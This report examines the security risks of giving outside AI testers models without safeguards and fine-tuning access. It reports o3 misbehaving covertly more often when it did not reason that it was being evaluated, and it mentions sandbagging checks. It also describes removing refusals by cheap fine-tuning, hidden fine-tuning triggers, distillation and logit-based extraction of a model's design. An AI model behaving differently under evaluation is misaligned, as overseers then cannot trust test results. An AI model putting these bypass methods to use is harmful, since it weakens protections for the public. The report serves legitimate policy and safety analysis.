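# The proliferation risk of giving outside testers AI models without safeguards and the means to fine-tune them

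## What outside testers ask for and why developers object

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Before releasing one, the large developers test it for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Several also bring in outside testers. Some of these are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Others are specialist organisations. METR measures how well models can carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception, Irregular tests hacking skill and SecureBio tests knowledge of dangerous biology.

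Outsiders can mostly test models only with developers' permission. Chan, an interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), said that testers therefore have to "stay on their good side". The two requests that matter most in the argument over access are for a version of the model without its safeguards and for a way to train the model further on data the testers choose. Developers worry that each of these puts a more dangerous system within reach of more people, any of whom could lose, leak or misuse it. They fear proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to people who were not meant to have it.

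### What the tests measure

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model could do for a person who wanted to cause large-scale harm if its safeguards did not stop it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish this from a safeguard test, which measures whether the protections hold under attack. Their study, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, was funded by Google and comes from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

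Some capability tests are exams, like SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Others are practical exercises, such as one in July 2026 in which UK AISI told several models to break into three connected environments in a "cyber range", a set of simulated networks, and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A third kind relies on expert judgement. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, both released in 2025, OpenAI invited specialists to work through biological scenarios they devised themselves, from start to finish, with a model that did not refuse. The specialists then scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

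The model that the public uses sits behind several layers of safeguards:

- **Refusal training.** During training the developer teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The habit ends up in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- **Safety classifiers.** These are separate filters that read prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. A developer can switch them off for one account and leave the model as it was.
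- **Account monitoring.** Staff and software watch how customers use the model, and the developer bans those who misuse it.

A tester who works through these layers can mistake a refusal for an inability. Suppose a model can solve a share *c* of the tasks in a test, and the safeguards stop it on a share *r* of all the tasks, regardless of whether it could solve them. The model then scores *c* × (1 − *r*). If it can solve 80% of the tasks but the safeguards stop it on 90%, it scores 8%, the same as a model that can solve only 8% and never refuses. The tester can count outright refusals, but the count does not show how the model would have done on those tasks, and vague or half-finished answers are harder to classify. Developers check their own results for the same error. Anthropic had a model search 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for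 refusals and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), according to a passage quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*.

An ability that the safeguards block still matters, because safeguards can fail. Somebody may find a prompt that gets past them, or steal the weights and train the refusals away, and the harm then depends on what the model can do without them. In a post on tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) said the purpose of lowering safeguards was "to measure underlying capability".

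### The two requests

A **safeguard-free variant** is a version of a model that the developer supplies with some or all safeguards removed or switched off. These variants differ in which safeguards are missing. In the mildest form, the developer turns off the classifiers but the model keeps any refusal training it had. UK AISI ran its July exercise with the classifiers for hacking requests disabled. The stronger form is a helpful-only model, which never had refusal training or has had it removed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes helpful-only models as ones that "answer any request, even if the request is harmful". A tester may also get a helpful-only model with no classifiers.

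A **fine-tuning interface** lets an outsider have the model trained further. The tester uploads a file of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the model should give, and the developer's servers run the extra training and store the altered model. The tester can then send prompts to the altered model but never holds a copy of it. Such services are already on sale, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) lists a public one from OpenAI. Testers want a service that does not screen their training data for dangerous content, since that content is often the point of the test.

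Fine-tuning can reveal more than a helpful-only model because refusals are only one reason a model may score low. A model may have an ability that ordinary prompting fails to bring out but that fine-tuning on a few hundred well-chosen examples might. It may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, reports an experiment on this behaviour in OpenAI's o3. When the researchers deleted the passages in which the model reasoned that it was probably under evaluation, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. The experiment edited the model's written reasoning and involved no fine-tuning, so it supports deeper access in general rather than fine-tuning in particular. Apollo Research nonetheless includes fine-tuning in the minimum access it calls for, along with reduced-safeguard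 variants and the model's raw reasoning.

A tester given a safeguard-free variant or a fine-tuning interface normally gets credentials, meaning a key or password, to a service that the developer runs and can shut off. The tester doesn't get the weights. Anyone who copies those can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, and the developer can't stop them. The size of the risk depends heavily on which kind of access a tester has, but much of the public argument doesn't clearly distinguish the two.

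### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With *black-box* access, the tester can only send prompts and read the outputs, which sometimes include the model's reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, and lets the tester fine-tune it on custom data. *White-box* access gives the tester full access to the internals, including the ability to read and change the model's internal states and to fine-tune it with a custom loss function, the formula that determines what training rewards and penalises.

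Under this scheme, a model without safeguards counts as black-box access because the tester still only exchanges text with it. Unfiltered fine-tuning counts as grey-box. The levels reflect how much of the system a tester can see or alter, not how much harm the tester could do. A model without safeguards sits at the lowest level even though it is the form of access most directly useful to a criminal. Authors also define the levels differently. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but classify full access to the weights as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer can offer white-box tools through an interface and keep the weights on its own servers.

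Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) partly shows how much access developers give in practice. Its survey asked companies for the deepest access they had given any outside tester before a release. The table lists the survey's five options beside Charnock and colleagues' levels.

| Access given to the tester | Level | Developers naming it as their deepest |
|---|---|---|
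| Normal interface, filters on | Black-box | None |
| Interface with safety filters off | Black-box | Google DeepMind |
| Helpful-only or base model, no filters | Black-box | OpenAI, Meta |
| Fine-tuning interface without safety screening | Grey-box; white-box with a custom loss function | None |
| Direct access to internal states or weights | White-box; grey-box if limited to viewing some internal states | None |

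The survey shows no answer from Anthropic to this question. Google DeepMind added that it had removed only the filters relevant to each tester's field. xAI also reported giving helpful-only access, for more than five weeks, in an earlier round of the survey, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Companies fill in these forms themselves, so the answers deserve some caution. For example, the Chinese developer Z.ai reported helpful-only access for an outside tester in the earlier round, but in the later one reported commissioning no such testing.

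An older post, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, recorded that Google DeepMind shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 1.5 Pro with outside testers only in safety-trained form and did not let them fine-tune the models. Some developers now routinely give testers models without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier fine-tuning access from OpenAI, but none of the companies in the 2026 survey reported granting it.

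### The objection, premise by premise

Developers tend to voice the objection in pieces. OpenAI's 2025 post says that by default it gives testers models "intended to be public or production-ready" and offers helpful-only models when a test needs them, adding that such access requires "strict security measures". In August 2026, after incidents at two of its outside testers, the company said it would review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards. Put together and stated in full, the argument has four premises:

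1. Each additional holder of access adds a chance of loss, whether by leak, theft or misuse.
2. What would be lost is more dangerous than the model the public already has.
3. A loss is hard to undo.
4. The testing gained is not worth that risk.

If each of *n* testers has an independent chance *p* of losing what it has been given, the chance of at least one loss is *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With ten testers and an illustrative 1% chance each, *P* is about 9.6%. Let *D* be the extra harm that a loss would allow beyond what people can already do with the public model, and let *B* be the harm that the deeper testing prevents. The developers' objection to giving testers this access succeeds when *P* × *D* is larger than *B*. Nobody has good figures for *P*, *D* or *B*, so the two sides have to argue about how large each one is.

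Giving a model to more holders creates more chances of loss, almost by definition, but how large the chance is for a given tester with a given kind of access remains an open question. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, accept that it carries risk. They write that a malicious evaluator planning a cyberattack "could use a helpful-only version of the model to assist them". They also accept that fine-tuning and access to the classifiers would teach a tester about harmful capabilities and ways round the filters, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. They regard deliberate misuse as an extreme case.

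Leaked access to a model without safeguards adds danger only to the extent that the public model's safeguards work. According to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, share one underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that the public Fable version blocks. An intruder with a vetted researcher's credentials could do that work too, but this would add little danger if a determined amateur could get past Fable's safeguards in an afternoon.

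This is awkward for both sides. A developer who stresses the danger of losing control of a safeguard-free variant assumes that the public model's safeguards work well, while a tester who stresses the need for such a variant usually assumes that they can fail. Both can be right, since safeguards may hold today and fail next year, but neither side can simply assume the level of protection that suits its argument.

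Reversibility depends heavily on the kind of access. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), in discussing training rather than outside testing, notes that a developer can end misuse through a public interface by taking the model off it, but cannot end the danger from stolen weights that way. By that reasoning, the third premise holds fully for weights but only partly for the two things testers request. A developer can cancel a stolen password within minutes of noticing the theft, but that is too late if the thief has already saved answers that include a working recipe or attack tool.

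Developers are less inclined to state the fourth premise outright than the others. OpenAI calls outside assessment critical to safety. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The dispute is about what deeper access adds. Charnock and colleagues say it makes tests more accurate, with fewer dangerous abilities missed and fewer false alarms, and gives governments and customers better reason to trust the results. They do not quantify either benefit.

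A developer can reply that it could get much of this benefit without giving outsiders the tools. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, OpenAI did the hostile fine-tuning itself and asked outside assessors to criticise the method, and their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI's reason was that few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment or skill for experiments on that scale. This arrangement gives fewer people access to the dangerous model, but the assessors must trust runs they did not conduct.

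### Public danger and trade secrets

In these discussions, "security" refers to two separate interests: the public's interest in preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading, and the developer's interest in preventing competitors from learning how it builds its models. Hurel and colleagues list leaked intellectual property, compromised models and exploitation by state-backed actors together as the risks of outside access, and most writing on the subject groups them in much the same way.

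Some losses harm one of the two interests much more than the other. A tester may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture by analysing the word probabilities it returns, which would help a rival firm but do little for a terrorist. Someone who steals a password to a helpful-only model learns hardly anything about how the developer built it, but can use all of its capabilities. The theft of weights harms both interests, which is perhaps why people who have weights in mind see no need to distinguish the two.

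Commercial risks and risks to the public also call for different remedies. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published with its 2025 post protect a broad range of confidential information: the company's finances, customers and programming techniques, its unreleased models, and anything the tester produces with them. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which are protected for as long as they remain secret. Such terms suit a commercial interest, because a firm that breaks them has assets and a reputation to lose, but they do little against a thief who never signed them. When a developer refuses access because of the danger to the public, it is fair to ask whether the item requested would endanger the public or only the company, and whether a non-disclosure agreement would already address the risk. Charnock and colleagues note a further,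 less often mentioned concern, that a developer's reputation may suffer if a tester's findings about its model become public, but this is hardly a reason for less testing.

Outsiders often cannot tell which interest decided a case. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI before its release in September 2026, as Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Ticong found no stated reason, and noted that the institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, although that too was restricted to selected American organisations. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute would keep its early access to frontier models after a White House hold, according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. If a government's hold led to the decision, the episode is weak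 evidence of what Anthropic itself thinks of the risk from testers.

### The reply in outline

Advocates of access accept that it carries some risk but argue that developers can keep the risk low. They say that developers can vet the few people involved, keep the weights in place by providing a remote interface open only to named users for agreed purposes, and log who did what. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to give qualified outside testers the model versions with the fewest safety measures. Anthropic has gone further in at least one case, giving employee-level access to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the independent group Redwood Research, according to the Future of Life Institute. Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access, including fine-tuning, is "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. They base this on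 safeguards that other industries use with auditors and inspectors, not on data about how often AI testers have lost material entrusted to them. Apollo Research holds that even white-box access is compatible with security, but says that developers and testers still have to build protected environments for it and that researchers have yet to work out the technical details.

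## What can be lost through each kind of access

An outside tester may have, or be able to get, five things worth stealing: the model's weights, credentials for a service, the model's answers, details of its design, and the tester's own records. They differ in what a thief can do with them and in how far the developer can undo the loss.

### Copied weights

Weights are the worst thing to lose, because the developer can neither shut off a stolen copy nor see what the thief does with it. The copy also lacks the classifiers and account monitoring, which run on the developer's servers. Its only remaining safeguard is refusal training, which a little fine-tuning can undo.

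Research on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights on purpose, shows that removing a model's safeguards takes little work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one group that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model, for under $200 of computing, and another that removed a model's safety training with roughly 100 examples. Developers have since had little success in finding safeguards that survive such treatment. Some have tried to make a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that these methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and that researchers have broken the best of them by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A newer idea is to confine a dangerous ability to a separate module that the developer leaves out of the release. So far this has worked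 only at small scale, and it would not help with a tester's copy, because a tester who wants to measure the ability needs the module.

Theft of the weights could also weaken the safeguards on the public service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models without the closed models' providers being able to see it. A stolen copy of the model the public uses would presumably be even more useful to them.

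A thief needs expensive hardware to run a frontier model, which rules out most individuals but not a state or a large company. The stolen copy loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it remains just as dangerous. If it could help someone make a pathogen when it was stolen, it still can ten years later.

Few testers have weights that could be stolen from them, since no developer in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey reported giving a tester the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes "de facto" white-box access, which lets a tester run any analysis on the model but not copy its weights. A thief would then have to break out of the tester's session and into the developer's own systems to get them.

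### Stolen credentials

Someone who steals a tester's credentials can do whatever the tester's account allows until the developer cancels those credentials. The damage depends on how quickly the thief can get answers and how long the theft goes unnoticed. If the account allows 1,000 requests a day and nobody notices for two weeks, the thief can collect up to 14,000 answers and will still have them after the credentials are cancelled.

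One credential can also lead to others. In August 2025, thieves stole the tokens that connected Drift, an AI chatbot from the firm Salesloft, to its customers' databases at the software company Salesforce. Hurel and colleagues recount that the thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data, mainly to find more credentials, such as keys to cloud accounts. The customers had guarded their own passwords well enough, but their supplier was the weak point. An outside tester could be a similar weak point for a developer.

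Access can outlast a tester's contract without any theft if the developer forgets to close the account and the key keeps working. Hurel and colleagues call this access persistence. An idle account may be more dangerous than one in daily use, because no tester would notice a stranger's requests.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers so that it copies the stronger model's abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor with enough of a model's answers can do it too, without access to the weights.

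The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 were very large. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes a June letter in which Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of drawing a further 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI then named these four firms and two others, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies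 Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

SCSP, a US think tank, puts the total from Anthropic's two disclosures at 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October, SCSP cautions that these figures are the company's allegations rather than independent counts. It adds that a narrowing gap between American and Chinese models does not prove that distillation is the cause.

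The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day over 45 days, from 22 April to 5 June. Each account averaged only about 26 a day, so any one of them could have passed for a busy customer. A testing organisation with a handful of accounts could not hide that much traffic, which makes it a poor channel for copying a model's general ability. But copying a narrow skill takes thousands of answers rather than millions, and a thorough test of that skill might well produce that many.

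As Anthropic and the agencies describe them, none of the campaigns ran through outside testers. But Anthropic lists security research programmes, educational accounts and start-ups among the channels that distillers most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Those distillers were impostors rather than vetted testers, but developers still have some reason to be wary of people who ask for access as researchers.

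Outputs from a safeguard-free variant could be more useful for distillation than public outputs, partly because they include material that safeguards would have removed. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured this difference for dangerous chemistry in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. Training a weaker open model on a stronger model's harmful answers closed 50.9% of the ability gap between them, while training it on harmless answers closed 33.7%. Harmless answers from a newer model closed 71.1% of the same gap, so the strength of the answering model mattered more than the safeguards did. A safeguard-free variant of the newest model would combine both advantages, but the study did not test that combination, and its results come from only eight tasks in one field.

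Testers may also see the model's raw reasoning, of which the public often gets only a summary. Distillers have tried to recover it. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind answers it had already given, and Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. The three agencies advise developers who suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly so that a model trained on them learns less, but a developer could hardly do that to a tester without spoiling the test.

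Early access is valuable in itself. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outside testers often work with a model weeks before customers can buy it.

How much these losses matter depends on who the thief is. The firms in the 2026 campaigns mostly wanted coding, reasoning and tool use, which public models already provide and seldom refuse. A variant without safeguards would offer them little beyond raw reasoning and early access. It would offer much more to someone who wanted a private model to help with weapons.

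A developer cannot take back what a distiller has collected. Banning an account stops only further collection, and Anthropic found that new accounts soon replaced banned ones. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. The distiller holds the weights of the finished copy, and Anthropic thinks such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The copies tend to be weaker than the original, so distillation is a smaller loss than the theft of the original's weights.

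### Partial recovery of a model's design

Detailed outputs can reveal facts about how a developer built a model. Before a language model picks its next word, it computes a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can use these scores to work out the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model.

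The last layer turns that internal list **g** into the scores **s** by multiplying it by a table of weights **W**, which has one row for each of the *l* entries in the vocabulary:

**s** = **W** × **g**

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. In the smallest LLaMA, an early Meta model, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096, so each output's 32,000 scores can vary in only 4,096 independent ways. An attacker can find *h* by collecting the sets of scores for many random prompts and counting how many it takes before every new set is a combination of earlier ones. A standard decomposition of the same data then gives **W**, up to a transformation that the attacker cannot determine.

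Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000. Nobody could run a model with what they obtained. In the LLaMA example, the last layer, **W**, holds about 131 million of the model's roughly 7 billion weights, or about 2%.

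OpenAI had approved the work on its models, and OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. OpenAI now also restricts the word probabilities from which an attacker could derive the scores. A contributor to its developer forum wrote, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, that no reasoning model since o1-preview had offered them, and another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect. But a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* still received probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off. A few probabilities alone do not make the attack possible again, because on commercial models it also relied on a setting that let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen words.

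Grey-box access gives testers some information that the public interface no longer provides. If a rival learns a model's width, the developer cannot undo the leak, but the information loses value as new designs replace the old one. A rival would learn far more from the training methods and data, which neither a safeguard-free variant nor a fine-tuning interface reveals.

### Transcripts and records of safeguard weaknesses

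Testing itself creates material worth stealing. A biology test on a helpful-only model leaves transcripts of its full answers to dangerous questions, sometimes with an expert's grades. A safeguard test leaves a list of prompts that got past the filters. Testers may keep these records on their own computers, where the developer's control over the interface doesn't protect them.

If a list of prompts that get past the safeguards leaks, the developer can partly repair the damage by retraining its classifiers to catch them. Until it does, anyone may use the prompts, and the list may point to a deeper weakness that takes longer to fix. The developer has no similar remedy if a correct answer about making a pathogen leaks.

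Transcripts can also be used to distill a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying up third parties' conversations with AI models as harder to stop than direct attacks. A distiller who bought or stole a tester's transcripts would not need an account with the developer and would leave no trace in its logs.

A tester who has only the normal interface, with every filter on, can still end up with a list of ways around the filters. That list can leak without an attacker, since somebody may leave a folder open or send a file to the wrong address.

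### The RUSI access-risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues tried to rate these dangers systematically in their May 2026 paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI). They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers. Participants and other specialists then reviewed the drafts. Google supported the project, so the paper may lean towards developers' worries, though Hurel and colleagues argue for more access under better security and against blanket restrictions.

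The paper sets out seven categories of security risk, plus weaponisation, which it treats as an outcome of the others. It rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of them. "Querying" means sending prompts and reading outputs. "Write access" means being able to change the model's internals, including by fine-tuning.

| Risk | Meaning | Querying | Write access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by distillation | Medium | Medium |
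| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets round the safeguards | High | High |
| Weaponisation | Someone uses the model's abilities to do real harm | Medium | High |
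| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains a tester's keys or passwords | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the agreed period | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access carries the highest risk of the kinds of access they considered. They place querying among the lowest-risk kinds, along with access to evaluation data and results, but stress that even the lower-risk kinds can give an attacker a foothold.

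These ratings describe how useful each kind of access would be to an attacker. "High" means that the access is a main way of carrying out the threat, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps substantially, and "Low" that it helps a little or indirectly. The ratings are expert judgements, described in the paper as "merely indicative", and are not derived from a count of incidents. According to the paper, some of the threats are hypothetical, and the real-world examples do not necessarily involve outside testers. The matrix therefore cannot supply a value for *P*, the chance that one of a developer's testers loses something.

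The paper is also limited in scope, covering only evaluation companies and independent researchers and not government testers such as UK AISI and CAISI. Their security may be better or worse than a small non-profit's, and the matrix can't be used to tell which.

For the dispute over the two requests, the matrix's choice of rows is a bigger problem than its ratings, because no row covers a model supplied without safeguards. Querying a helpful-only model falls under "querying", where the only High rating is for getting round safeguards, which this model does not have. The Medium rating for weaponisation is probably too low for such a model. Neither developers nor testers could therefore fairly cite the matrix as evidence of whether safeguard-free access is dangerous.

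The row for write access has the opposite fault, because it covers too much. It groups a tester who uploads a training file to the developer's servers with someone who can edit the model directly. Manipulation is a concern partly because a tampered model would affect everyone who uses it afterwards, but a fine-tuning interface normally produces a separate version that only the tester can reach. The theft rating depends on the attacker being able to take the weights, which such an interface keeps on the developer's machines. The High ratings for safety bypass and weaponisation fit the interface much better, since fine-tuning can remove refusals.

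### The routes compared

| Route | What the thief or leaker has | Can the developer undo it? | Access that opens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The whole model, usable offline, with removable safeguards | No | Direct access to the weights or to the machines that hold them |
| Stolen or forgotten credentials | Everything the account allows | Yes, once noticed, except for saved answers | Any remote access; worst with a safeguard-free variant or fine-tuning |
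| Distillation | A weaker copy of some abilities | No; a ban stops only further collection | Any access to answers; more useful without safeguards or with raw reasoning |
| Partial recovery of the design | Facts such as the width, perhaps the last layer | No, but the facts go out of date | Grey-box access that includes detailed word probabilities |
| Leaked transcripts | Dangerous answers and material for distillation | No | Any; worst with a safeguard-free variant |
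| Leaked records of safeguard weaknesses | Ways past the filters | Partly, by repairing the filters | Any test of safeguards, even through the normal interface |

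## What a fine-tuning interface adds to the risk

A tester who fine-tunes a model through a remote interface never holds its weights, and in that respect poses no more risk than one who only sends prompts. But each fine-tuning job creates new things that someone could steal or misuse. Some are stored on the developer's servers and others on the tester's computers.

### The steps of a remote job

Fine-tuning usually starts with the customer writing a file of training examples, as described in *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI's guide for paying customers. OpenAI accepts as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. For a test of dangerous biology, the file might hold expert answers to questions that the public model refuses, which would make it hazardous before any training starts. A thief could use the file to train an open-weight model, without needing the developer's model.

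The customer then uploads the file and chooses a base model. The training can adjust all of the model's weights, but a cheaper method leaves those alone and trains a small add-on. Wherever the original model uses a table of weights **W**, the altered model uses

**W′** = **W** + **B** × **A**

where **B** and **A** are two thin tables that the training fills in. If **W** has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If **B** has only 16 columns and **A** only 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 between them, less than 1% as many. A stolen add-on is of little use to anyone who lacks **W**, so a developer that trains this way has less to guard than one that stores a complete retrained model for every job.

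When training ends, the developer stores the altered model under a new name. One job can leave several such models. OpenAI keeps a working copy from each of the last three passes through the data, and it lets customers use a finished model as the starting point for another job. Careful testers also have reason to repeat jobs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used in training and found inconsistent safety results. Five runs of one job could leave 15 usable models, and anyone with the tester's credentials could use them without knowing how to train a model.

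The tester measures the result of fine-tuning, changes the training examples or settings, and tries again. The notes from these attempts show what did and did not bring out the dangerous ability, which could save an attacker much trial and error on another model. Testers usually keep these notes and the original examples on their own machines, so both remain after the altered model is deleted.

### The checks that testers need relaxed

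Companies that sell fine-tuning to the public check for misuse at several points. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the checks on fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft scans the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and stops the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the altered model and withholds it if too many answers are harmful. OpenAI tests fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including advice on illicit acts, and blocks those that fail. Providers may also filter a deployed model's inputs and outputs.

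A good dangerous-capability test would fail these checks by design, but the developer doesn't have to lift all of them. A biology test doesn't require a model to produce hate speech or sexual content, so the developer could keep those checks and exempt only the tester's subject.

The protection lost by exempting a tester depends on how well the checks work. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker may use training data that looks entirely innocent, and that the altered model may then behave well until it receives a trigger known only to the attacker. Checks that a skilled attacker can evade mainly stop careless or unskilled customers. Exempting a vetted tester therefore removes less protection than it first appears to, but it also helps a thief who steals the tester's password and could not have evaded the checks.

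Testers cannot use the public services to fine-tune the newest models. OpenAI's guide lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, for this kind of training, and the company is closing the service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and even active customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Testers who want to fine-tune one of OpenAI's current frontier models need a private arrangement, whether or not it includes the checks.

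### More capable or merely willing

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found, in experiments with 150 fine-tuned versions of two models, that fine-tuning can weaken or remove a model's refusals. A helpful-only model is already willing to answer. The danger is greater if fine-tuning makes a model more capable in a dangerous field than any model the developer has made.

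Test scores help to separate these dangers. A helpful-only model can solve some share of the tasks, *c*, and a model whose fine-tuning has only removed its refusals scores the same. If the training also teaches the model something, the score rises to *c′*. Fine-tuning then adds *c′* − *c* for a misuser who already has a helpful-only model. In a hypothetical case where the score rose from 80% to 85%, the misuser would gain 5 percentage points. The gain could be much larger on tasks the model could hardly do before fine-tuning.

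Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model as hard as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the model was given a web browser and tasks related to creating threats. For hacking, it was trained on contests in which it had to break into systems to find hidden text. It still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below "High", the danger level at which the company's policy calls for stronger protections. OpenAI also tested a version trained only to stop refusing, which shows how much of any gain came from willingness alone. METR (2025), which reviewed the experiments, had asked for figures that separated refusals from lack of ability.

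Someone who already had a helpful-only version of o3 would have had little reason to want the fine-tuned gpt-oss. But the experiment started from a weaker model, so it doesn't show how much more capable the same training would make the strongest one. It does suggest that an outside tester is unlikely to outdo the developer through skill alone, since OpenAI used what its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls a "field-leading training stack".

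A tester with better data than the developer could give a model abilities that the developer has never seen. A government institute, for example, may have expert or secret material that no AI company holds. Fine-tuning may also restore knowledge that a developer left out on purpose. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. In chemistry experiments, Kaunismaa and colleagues also found a real gain in ability from training on another model's answers, though in a weaker model and a narrow field.

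Most thieves would have trouble achieving such a gain themselves. They would need good training examples, and anyone who can write a few hundred correct answers about making a pathogen has little need for a model's help. Hacking is a partial exception, because a computer can check whether an attempt worked. OpenAI's guide also mentions a type of fine-tuning that grades a model's outputs, which a thief with access to it could use to improve a model on tasks without knowing the solutions. A state with its own experts would not lack examples either. Other thieves would find it easiest to use a model that the tester has already fine-tuned and left on the account.

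### Custody and deletion

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) suggests fine-tuning interfaces as a reversible way to support more uses of a model. The developer can delete an altered model from its own servers, but it can't delete answers or training data that others have saved.

The usual terms of commercial fine-tuning services are unsuitable for a dangerous model. Microsoft encrypts a stored fine-tuned model and lets only the customer who made it use it, and that customer can delete it at any time. OpenAI keeps fine-tuned models available until it retires the base model. Under such terms, a variant that a tester has forgotten could remain usable for a year or more. A safer contract would set a deletion date and require the developer to delete every copy, including those saved partway through training.

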